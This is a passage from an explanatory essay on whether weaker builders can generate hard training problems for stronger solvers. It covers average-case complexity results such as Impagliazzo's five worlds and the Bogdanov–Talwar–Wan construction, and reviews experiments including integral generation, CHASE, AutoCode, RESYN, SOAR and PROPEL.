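Builders of training problems often filter similarly, discarding those that some model solves easily. The theorem guarantees harder problems for every efficient solver only if some of the original problems were hard for all such solvers. Without that guarantee, a stronger solver may solve the remaining problems easily, as BERT did with SWAG.

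### Professor Grouse's revenge

According to a well-known story, Carl Friedrich Gauss embarrassed his schoolteacher by quickly adding the numbers from 1 to 100. In *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, Impagliazzo (1995) imagines that the teacher, Professor Grouse, wants revenge. Grouse has to set problems that Gauss cannot solve, then show the class the answers. Whether he can do this depends on which of five possible worlds he lives in.

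| World | What is true there | How Grouse does |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something close to it | Gauss can solve any problem whose answer Grouse could show the class |
| Heuristica | Hard NP problems exist but take a long time to find | Grouse may need a week to find a problem that Gauss can't solve in a day |
| Pessiland | Hard problems are easy to produce, but there are no one-way functions | Gauss is stumped, but so is Grouse |
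| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography is impossible | Grouse stumps Gauss and shows the answer |
| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography is possible too | Grouse and a favorite student can agree on a problem and its answer by talking in front of Gauss, who still can't solve it |

Impagliazzo thought Cryptomania was the closest to the real world, but nobody has proved which world we live in. Minicrypt and Cryptomania are the only worlds where answer-first construction can produce problems that no efficient solver can solve. In Heuristica, a builder can produce problems that are too hard for a solver only by working longer than the solver does.

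### Hard problems without known answers

In Pessiland, a builder could produce hard problems but would not know their answers. It might, for example, choose the clauses of a 3-SAT formula at random without knowing whether the formula has a solution. If the builder instead picks a solution first and chooses clauses that fit it, the solution is one of its random choices. Pessiland has no one-way functions, so a solver can usually work back from the formula to choices that would have produced it, and those choices include a solution.

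If Krzakala and colleagues are right about quiet planting, some random formulas would share this weakness. A solver that could undo the planting would also solve random formulas at the same densities, so the hard problems in Pessiland would have to come from somewhere else.

A builder in Pessiland could still know that its problems have answers. Pass and Venkitasubramaniam (2020), in *Is it Easier to Prove Theorems that are Guaranteed to be True?*, proved that if some NP problem is hard on average, then one-way functions exist, or there is a hard-on-average problem for which every instance has a solution, or both. Factoring random numbers is a possible example of such a problem, since every whole number above 1 has prime factors, but nobody has proved that it is hard. A builder can choose the number without knowing its factors.

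To prove this, Pass and Venkitasubramaniam treat a hard problem as a game between a challenger, who sends a random problem, and a solver. A known method ensures that a solver with unlimited time can always win, but it adds an extra round of messages. They show that if one-way functions do not exist, removing the extra round does not make the game easy. This leaves a single random problem that always has a solution. The result has a small gap, because the original problem has to be hard at all large lengths, while the new one may be hard only at infinitely many.

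For reinforcement learning, knowing that an answer exists may be enough if the checker can test answers directly. But without a reference answer, the builder can't train a solver to imitate a solution, give the solver hints, or confirm that the checker accepts a correct answer.

### Making a solver reveal its failures

If one-way functions exist, a single builder can produce problems that defeat every efficient solver. Defeating one particular solver requires a weaker assumption. Earlier researchers had shown that if P ≠ NP, then for any proposed efficient SAT solver, a program can find formulas on which that solver fails, but their method did not provide the solutions. Bogdanov, Talwar and Wan (2009) showed in *Hard instances for satisfiability and quasi-one-way functions* how to use the solver itself to get the solutions too.

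The builder starts by writing a formula $\Phi_n$ that amounts to the statement "there is a solvable formula of length at most $n$ for which this solver finds no solution". It then gives $\Phi_n$ to the solver. There are two cases to handle:

- **The solver finds a solution to $\Phi_n$.** That solution spells out a formula on which the solver fails, along with a satisfying assignment for it. The builder now has a hard problem and its answer.
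- **The solver keeps failing on these formulas.** When $\Phi_n$ does have a solution, it is itself a formula on which the solver fails, but the builder still has to find the solution. Any failed formula with a satisfying assignment will do, so the builder uses a smaller formula of the same type. That formula also needs a solution, so the builder uses a smaller one again. It continues until it reaches a formula short enough to solve by trying every assignment, then fills in the solutions to the larger ones.

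A solver can supply solutions to formulas on which it fails, because $\Phi_n$ is longer than the formula it describes, and the solver may succeed on the longer one.

Bogdanov and colleagues extended the method to all solvers with the same time limit. The builder combines many of them into one solver that runs each in turn, then looks for a formula that the combined solver fails on. This takes more time than any individual solver has, so in Impagliazzo's story, Grouse can win by spending longer preparing the problem than Gauss will spend on solving it. The method doesn't require one-way functions, only the assumption that no efficient method, even a randomized one, can solve all NP problems.

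This is impractical for training language models because the formula has to describe the solver's own calculation. A model with a billion parameters does roughly two billion arithmetic operations for each token, or piece of a word, that it writes, so the formula for a 1,000-token attempt would have to encode about two trillion operations. A solver that learned to handle such formulas would also be learning about calculations like its own, which few developers need it to understand.

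### Producing every hard problem of a kind

Even if no efficient solver can solve a builder's problems, the builder may still produce only some of the hard problems of a given kind. Yehuda and colleagues proved that this limit is unavoidable for certain yes-or-no questions. Their networks had failed on database queries that came from outside their generator.

If NP ≠ coNP, as most theorists think, no efficient generator that produces each question with its correct label, "yes" or "no", can produce every instance of an NP-complete problem. Under the same assumption, the instances it does produce form an easier sub-problem that is not NP-hard.

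The proof again uses the generator's random choices. Suppose the generator produces an unsolvable formula with the label "no". Anyone with the list of these choices can rerun the generator and confirm that it produces this formula and label. The list is therefore a short proof that the formula has no solution. If the generator could produce every unsolvable formula this way, each would have a short proof, and NP would equal coNP. The argument requires only that the list exists, even if nobody can find it.

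The difficulty comes from the formulas labeled "no". Planting can produce every solvable formula, so the theorem doesn't restrict a builder that only asks solvers to find solutions. No one yet knows whether every NP problem has an efficient generator that covers all its "yes" instances.

A generator may also be able to produce a problem but do so too rarely to be useful. Karg, Köbler and Schuler (1999), in *The Complexity of Generating Test Instances*, studied generators that must produce each problem about as often as it occurs in practice, within a factor that grows no faster than a power of the problem's length. Osamu Watanabe had already shown that for some NP problems, even a generator limited to solvable instances probably cannot do this. Karg and colleagues also allowed unsolvable instances and occasional wrong labels, and proved that no such generator exists for an NP-complete problem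 unless the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes that extends NP, collapses to a few levels, which most theorists think very unlikely.

In the worst case, every problem a generator can produce is trivial. Yehuda and colleagues start with an NP-hard set of strings, built so that efficient programs almost never produce a member of it. They then put a 0 or a 1 in front of each string. If the first digit is 1, the right label is "yes" for strings outside the set and "no" for strings in it; if the first digit is 0, the labels are reversed. Because an efficient generator almost always produces strings outside the set, a solver can get nearly every label right by reading only the first digit, even though the full problem is still NP-hard. This example is artificial, but Yehuda and colleagues suspect that many NP-hard problems have the same weakness in a milder form.

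### Why easier problems can still be hard

This theorem is consistent with invulnerable generators for NP-complete problems such as SAT, because a problem that is easier than an NP-hard one can still be too hard for every efficient solver.

The answer to "Does 1,081 have a factor between 2 and 30?" is yes, because 23 is a factor. If the limit is 20, the answer is no. The factorization 23 × 47 proves both answers, so questions like these are in both NP and coNP and are almost certainly not NP-hard.

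With two 300-digit primes, the questions may still be very hard. A solver that could answer them for any limit could find the smaller prime by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 1,000 questions. So the questions are about as hard as factoring the number. Karg and colleagues use factoring as an example of a problem that is easy to generate with its answer but has no known efficient solution, even on average.

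The theorem also applies only to generators that provide labels. Yehuda and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning does not need labels, so a developer could give a solver random formulas and have a checker test its answers. But the developer would then have no guarantee that each problem has an answer.

### Fixed budgets and stronger solvers

These theorems are about problems of unlimited length, but a model in training faces problems of a particular length with a fixed budget for each attempt, which can help the builder. Suppose a problem of length $n$ takes $n^2$ steps to build and $n^4$ steps to solve. In theory it is easy, because both numbers are powers of $n$. But at length 1,000, the builder needs a million steps and the solver needs a trillion. Such a problem can be too hard for a model to solve within its budget even if no one-way functions exist.

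Even a small advantage for the builder can add up. Impagliazzo considers problems that take twice as long to solve as to think up, where each solution suggests the next problem. If the first takes one hour to think up and two to solve, the second has taken three hours to think up and takes six to solve. The total time triples with each problem, reaching 59,049 hours, or nearly seven years, after ten problems.

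The builder's advantage can disappear when the solver improves. Impagliazzo pointed out in 1995 that there was no theoretical reason for factoring to be hard. People believed it was hard because twenty years of intense research had not produced a fast method, yet the methods had improved greatly in that time.

AI systems have recently weakened several such beliefs. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its researchers used the model Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Breaking a signature scheme resembles solving an answer-first problem, because the scheme's user chooses a secret key and publishes a second key calculated from it. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the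 mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models.

The two companies also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve the hardest 3-SAT formulas grows exponentially with the number of variables. Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 percent as a result, then raised it by a point after a related conjecture was proved.

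If someone discovers a new solving method but solving time still grows much faster than building time, the builder can make the problems longer. If the new method is efficient and fast in practice, longer problems help much less, and the builder may need a different construction.

### No gradual path for learning

The hardest problems with known answers are also poor training material, because a solver that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. Suppose a problem can be solved only by guessing a secret string of 20 zeros and ones. About one guess in a million is right, and a checker that only marks answers right or wrong gives no credit for getting most of the digits right, so failed attempts don't show the solver how to improve.

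Starting with easier versions helps only if the methods that work on them also work on the harder ones. A solver trained to factor products of four-digit primes can learn trial division, which requires testing at most 1,229 primes. For products of 300-digit primes, the same method could require more than $10^{297}$ divisions. The solver would need a different method, and practice on small numbers does little to encourage one.

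A developer who wants training problems therefore has to filter them differently from a cryptographer, because repeatedly discarding whatever the current solver can solve leaves the problems it can learn least from. The useful problems are those the solver solves occasionally. Whether a weaker builder will produce many of them, and whether practice on them will improve a stronger solver, cannot be determined from complexity theory.

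## What experiments show about weaker models setting harder problems

A program that multiplies primes can set only factoring problems, including ones it could never solve, while a language model can write problems on almost any subject. But the model makes mistakes, even in the easy direction of a calculation, and it may not be able to tell a hard problem from a broken one. Several research groups have measured how well models write problems.

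### Four kinds of evidence

Four measurements help to show whether a weaker model can set useful problems for a stronger one:

- The builder's own solve rate when the experimenter withholds the answer. If the builder usually succeeds, starting from the answer has gained it little.
- A stronger model's solve rate. A problem that defeats a small model may be trivial for a larger one.
- An independent check of soundness. Without one, a low solve rate may only mean that the problems are broken.
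- Gains on tests that other people built. A solver trained on the problems should improve on these tests, and by more than it would from ordinary training problems.

For training, the gains matter most, because problems can be sound and hard without teaching a solver anything.

Some results from earlier sections include gains of this kind, but in none of them had a weaker language model built problems to train a stronger one. In Self-play SWE-RL, the same model built and solved the problems. The Lyapunov models that beat existing solvers were trained on problems made by a conventional program.

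### Integrals from a small builder

Lai and colleagues ran the most direct test. Their builder and solver both started as copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters. The builder receives a function, turns it into a more complicated one, and differentiates the result to get an integration problem. In one case it started from $x-\arctan x$ and divided by $1+x^2$:

$$\frac{d}{dx}\left(\frac{x-\arctan x}{1+x^2}\right)=\frac{2x\arctan x-x^2}{(1+x^2)^2}.$$

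The solver sees only the right-hand side and has to find the function on the left. Before it does, SymPy differentiates the builder's answer and rejects the problem if the result doesn't match. If $s$ is the solve rate, the builder's reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}1-s & \text{if SymPy accepts the problem,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A valid problem receives the highest reward when the solver never succeeds, so this formula encourages the builder to write some problems that are too hard to learn from. The reward in Self-play SWE-RL, by contrast, drops sharply when the solver always fails.

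After imitating 320 examples written by a larger model, deepseek-chat, the builder produced valid problems only 30.6 percent of the time. After 50 steps of reinforcement learning, 65.2 percent of its problems were valid, although the valid ones had become slightly easier. By step 200, 75.5 percent were valid, and the valid ones had become harder, with their solve rate falling from 42.0 to 17.6 percent.

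Software could have done the differentiation, as it did for the original integration data sets, and prevented most of the errors. The model's contribution is choosing the functions. It learns which ones have derivatives that are hard to integrate, whereas Lample and Charton's program sampled functions at random.

The original 4-billion-parameter model failed all ten attempts on 1,144 of 4,076 accepted problems. This is good evidence that the builder sets problems it can't reliably solve, though a model with a 10 percent chance of success on each attempt would still fail all ten about 35 percent of the time. The attempts also came from the model before any training, so the trained builder might do better.

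### How much the solver gained

On competition problems derived from the MIT Integration Bee, training raised the solver's success rate from 28.8 to 51.0 percent. The main rival method, R-Zero, reached 30.5 percent after three rounds. R-Zero also has one model write problems for another, but it treats the solver's most common answer as correct, without an independent check.

The first version of the paper reported a smaller rise, to 45.4 percent. For that version, the table shows the percentage of single attempts that succeeded on three sets of human-written problems.

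| Training | Competition (66 problems) | Qualifier (177) | Textbooks and websites (532) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 | 52.5 | 43.3 |
| R-Zero, three rounds | 30.5 | 62.0 | 51.0 |
| Existing problems | 38.8 | 66.5 | 60.3 |
| Existing problems and the deepseek-chat examples | 43.0 | 66.4 | 57.5 |
| Existing problems and the builder's problems | 45.4 | 69.4 | 64.7 |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary reinforcement learning on existing problems. On the largest set, it added 17.0 of the 21.4 points, and the builder's problems added the other 4.4. On the competition set, the builder's problems beat the best alternative by 2.4 points in the first version and about 8 in the revised one. That set has only 66 problems, so 8 points is about five more solved.

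The comparison with R-Zero makes the method look better than this. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the checker, because R-Zero started without the existing problems or the examples from deepseek-chat. Lai and colleagues describe it as a comparison of complete systems.

### Whether larger models would benefit

To see whether the problems were hard for stronger models, Lai and colleagues selected 1,000 integrals that the 4-billion-parameter model had never solved, and 100 problems from a second experiment in general mathematics. They gave both sets to three larger models from the same family. The table, again from the first version, shows the percentage of problems solved.

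| Model size | Integrals, one attempt | Integrals, eight attempts | General mathematics, one attempt | General mathematics, eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 39.5 | 79.0 | 34.5 | 59.1 |
| 14 billion | 49.2 | 85.5 | 41.5 | 67.9 |
| 32 billion | 47.0 | 86.0 | 41.3 | 70.7 |

A model eight times the builder's size therefore failed on more than half its attempts. SymPy had confirmed a correct answer for every integral, so invalid problems can't explain the failures on integrals.

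These averages fall within the range that suits reinforcement learning, but the problems vary widely in difficulty. If the largest model had a 47 percent chance of solving each integral, it would fail all eight attempts on fewer than 1 percent of them. It failed all eight on 14 percent, so the set must mix problems the model solves easily with others it almost never solves.

Lai and colleagues take these results as evidence that stronger models can benefit from training on a weaker model's problems. The solve rates make this plausible, but the experiment didn't train any of the larger models, so it shows only that the problems challenge them. A direct test would train the 32-billion-parameter model on the small builder's problems and compare its gain with the gains from training on existing problems and on problems it writes itself.

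### General mathematics with a model as the checker

Software can't check most mathematics problems as easily as it can check integrals. In the general mathematics experiment, the builder writes a harder version of an existing problem with a full solution, and a language model judges whether the problem and solution are valid. The solver's overall score on eight sets of problems rose from 56.8 to 69.0 percent. Ordinary reinforcement learning on existing problems raised it to 67.6 percent, so the builder's problems added 1.4 points.

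This is weaker evidence about small builders than the integration result. The final judge was GPT-5.4, a far stronger model than the builder, and the builder had again learned from examples written by deepseek-chat. The solver also never trained on the hardest problems, because the training set kept only problems that the original model already solved between 10 and 90 percent of the time.

Problems that were both hard and valid were scarce. GPT-5.4 accepted 44.9 percent of the candidates for the training set. For the test of larger models, checks for validity and duplicates reduced 2,129 apparently hard candidates to 100. The integration results show the same pattern more reliably, because SymPy did the checking. The harder a group of problems seemed, the larger the share that was invalid.

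### Long problems from short steps

A builder with no software to check its work can add difficulty in small steps, each simple enough for other models to check. CHASE, from *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation* (Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau, 2025), is one version of this method.

For mathematics, the builder starts from a school word problem with a known answer, such as one in which Jack ends up with 4 pens. It adds that Jill has three times as many pens as Jack, and the new question is how many Jill has. The builder already has Jack's total, so it only has to multiply by 3. The new problem doesn't state Jack's total, so the solver has to work it out first. Two other models check each added step separately, and the builder discards the step if either disagrees with its answer. The finished problems have between two and eight parts.

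The combined problem is harder than its parts because errors accumulate. A solver that gets each part right 95 percent of the time will get all eight parts of a problem right only 66 percent of the time.

GPT-4o-mini built 500 such problems and solved 48.4 percent of them when it saw only the statements. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best of 15 models tested, solved 65.4 percent. Models also did poorly on problems they had built in other subjects. GPT-4o correctly answered 55.3 percent of its own questions about long documents, and GPT-4o-mini completed fewer than 20 percent of its own programming tasks.

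Much of this difficulty came from selection. Patel and colleagues started with about 1,500 mathematics problems and removed roughly three quarters of those that GPT-4o-mini could solve, which left 500. The model must have solved well over three quarters of the original set for this filter to remove about 1,000 problems.

The construction method still made a difference. Patel and colleagues also asked a model directly for harder versions of existing problems and discarded the same proportion of solved problems. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 85.7 percent on the resulting set, 20 points higher than on the CHASE problems. Of 100 problems made this way, 34 contained errors.

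Training on a weak builder's chains of easy steps helped solvers only a little with a stronger builder's chains, even though the two kinds of problem had the same structure. Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model, built and checked about 10,000 problems by the same method. Training on them raised its score on GPT-4o-mini's problems from 30.0 to 34.7 percent. Two other small models gained 1.4 and 2.6 points.

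### Contest problems

Problems for programming contests are a more demanding test, because a good one needs an original idea as well as a correct answer. In *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a language model alters the conditions of an existing contest problem and writes two solutions, an efficient one and a brute-force one that is slow but unlikely to be wrong. The system runs both on many inputs, including all the small cases it can cover, and rejects the problem if their outputs differ. This check raised the share of correct reference solutions from 86 to 94 percent.

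About 4.2 percent of the problems were too hard for the model that wrote them, although other models or people could solve them. The share is probably small because the problems were mostly built by forward construction. The builder has to produce an efficient solution to every problem, and it can usually do so again as a solver. Zhou and colleagues suggest that models might improve by training on the problems they can write but not solve, but leave this for later work.

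On average, the new problems were 334 points harder than the originals on the rating scale of Codeforces, a contest website. Expert competitors judged 3.2 percent of them good enough for the top international contests. Most of the problems combined familiar techniques or required complicated programming, and few depended on a clever observation.

Models were also poor at judging the results. Quality ratings from OpenAI's o3 were almost uncorrelated with the experts' ratings (0.07), while the experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.71 with each other. The ratings from o3 and GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.72, so a second model would mostly have repeated the first one's errors. A builder that relies on models to pick its best problems may therefore discard the ones that experts would value.

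### Writing a checker instead of an answer

A builder can also avoid solving a problem by writing only a program that checks answers to it. A Sudoku checker, for example, needs only the rules. *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this approach gives better training problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote programs that generate puzzles at five levels of difficulty and check the answers. The 418 programs left after filtering supplied 16,000 puzzles for training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

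The experiment compared three ways for the builder to supply the reward. The table gives the resulting scores on BIG-Bench Hard, which has 23 kinds of reasoning task, and on its harder successor, BIG-Bench Extra Hard.

| What the builder provides | BIG-Bench Hard | BIG-Bench Extra Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 65.9 | 11.2 |
| An answer worked out in words | 68.8 | 14.3 |
| An answer calculated by code | 74.9 | 14.2 |
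| A checker written in code | 75.2 | 14.6 |

On the easier test, using code instead of written reasoning raised the score by about 6 points. Writing a checker instead of calculating the answer added only 0.3 points. On the harder test, the three methods scored within half a point of each other, which is about the margin of error.

He and colleagues had expected checkers to help because they let the builder set problems it can't solve. The small difference between the two uses of code gives this explanation little support. Some of the checkers solve the puzzles anyway. For example, the checker for puzzles about the cheapest path through a grid calculates the lowest cost and compares it with the solver's answer.

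The experiment also provides little evidence about weak builders, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much stronger than the solver. Its filters removed any kind of puzzle that Claude never solved at any level. The gains on BIG-Bench Hard may come partly from the choice of topics, because the builder took many of its ideas from sample problems, one for each of the test's tasks.

The variety of programs had a clearer effect than the use of checkers. With the total held at about 16,000 puzzles, training on puzzles from 400 programs gave a score of 75.2 percent, compared with 69.9 percent for 100 programs.

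### Easier problems for a solver that is stuck

A weak builder might be useful even if it never writes a hard problem. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, asked whether a model can write easier exercises that help it learn to solve problems it cannot yet solve. They collected competition problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. Their system, SOAR, makes two copies of that model, one to write exercises and one to train on them.

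The builder never sees the hard problems. It writes 64 questions with answers, and the solver trains on them for ten steps. The builder's reward is the improvement in the solver's score on a sample of the hard problems. If the average improvement is large enough, that solver becomes the new starting point, and the system saves the questions that helped the solver improve.

Sundaram and colleagues then trained fresh copies of the model on the saved questions, followed by the hard problems, and tested them on unseen hard problems. On problems from the MATH collection, these copies solved about 19 percent within 32 attempts, compared with 9.6 percent for copies trained only on the hard problems. Giving the latter four times as many attempts per problem during training added only 2.8 points. On a second collection, the saved questions added 4.2 points.

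The trained builder was no better than the original model at solving the hard problems. So a builder can learn to write exercises that prepare a solver for hard problems without learning to solve those problems itself. Problems written by people can still help more where they exist. The saved questions gave about three quarters of the gain from adding MATH's 6,750 training problems.

Surprisingly, Claude 4.5 Sonnet judged that only 32.8 percent of the saved questions came with a fully correct answer and that 63 percent were well posed. One ill-posed question asks for $x$ given only that $f(x)=(x^2+1)/(x-1)$, and its reference answer is 2. Sundaram and colleagues also trained three builders with a reward for moderate difficulty, as in many self-play systems. These builders' answers were correct more often (55 percent), but their questions were much less varied and helped solvers less. Questions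 from one of the three builders made solvers' performance collapse.

Sundaram and colleagues conclude that, for a solver that is stuck, a question's structure matters more than whether its answer is correct. Another possible explanation is that many wrong reference answers do no harm, because a question with a wrong answer has no effect unless one of the solver's attempts matches that answer. Such a match is a real risk when the builder and solver are copies of one model, since they may make the same mistakes.

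The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because it didn't compare right and wrong answers to the same questions. It also used at most a few hundred questions. Over a long training run, a solver would have many more chances to learn the builder's mistakes.

### The cost of selecting by solve rate

Measuring how much a solver improves after every batch of questions takes a lot of compute, because the solver has to be retrained each time. Most systems instead reward the builder for problems that the solver solves at a target rate. Estimating that rate still takes several attempts at each problem, and an attempt to repair software can last tens of minutes.

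*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (Wolf, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes PROPEL, a method that reduces computation by predicting the solve rate. The solver first attempts a large collection of generated tasks. The results are used to train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict which tasks have a solve rate in a target range, which is one to three successes in eight attempts for mathematics and short programs. The probe's input is the internal activations of a frozen copy of the builder as it processes the task. While the builder trains, its reward for a valid task is the probe's score, so the solver doesn't have to attempt the task.

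In one experiment, the builder wrote short Python functions and the solver had to reconstruct them from examples. Training with the probe raised the share of tasks in the target range from 10.1 to 20.0 percent and took 22,592 solver attempts. Rewarding the builder based on real solve rates took 53,664 attempts and raised the share to only 14.0 percent. For software bugs in projects the builder had not trained on, the share in the target range rose from 9.8 to 19.6 percent.

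The probes were not very accurate. When tasks inside and outside the range are given equal weight, the probes classified 59 to 66 percent correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The probe for software bugs did worst, and its training labels were the noisiest. Because attempts are slow, the solver made only three per bug, and a bug with one or two successes was labeled in range. A bug that the solver repairs 70 percent of the time would be labeled in range 63 percent of the time.

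Training against a fixed probe also made the tasks less varied. About 74 percent of the Python tasks were about sorting or ordering, up from 32 percent before training. Using two probes and taking the lower score reduced this only to 69 percent, and the share of tasks in the target range fell to 17.3 percent. On the unfamiliar software projects, the share of valid bugs dropped from 83.6 to 75.1 percent.

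The main results count tasks in the target difficulty range but do not measure how much a solver learns from them. A solver trained on the Python tasks would spend most of its time on sorting, and the experiments with RESYN suggest that it would learn more from a wider range of tasks. In Self-play SWE-RL, rewarding the builder for difficulty as well as validity made little difference to the solver, so doubling the number of tasks at the right difficulty may produce much less than twice the improvement in the solver.
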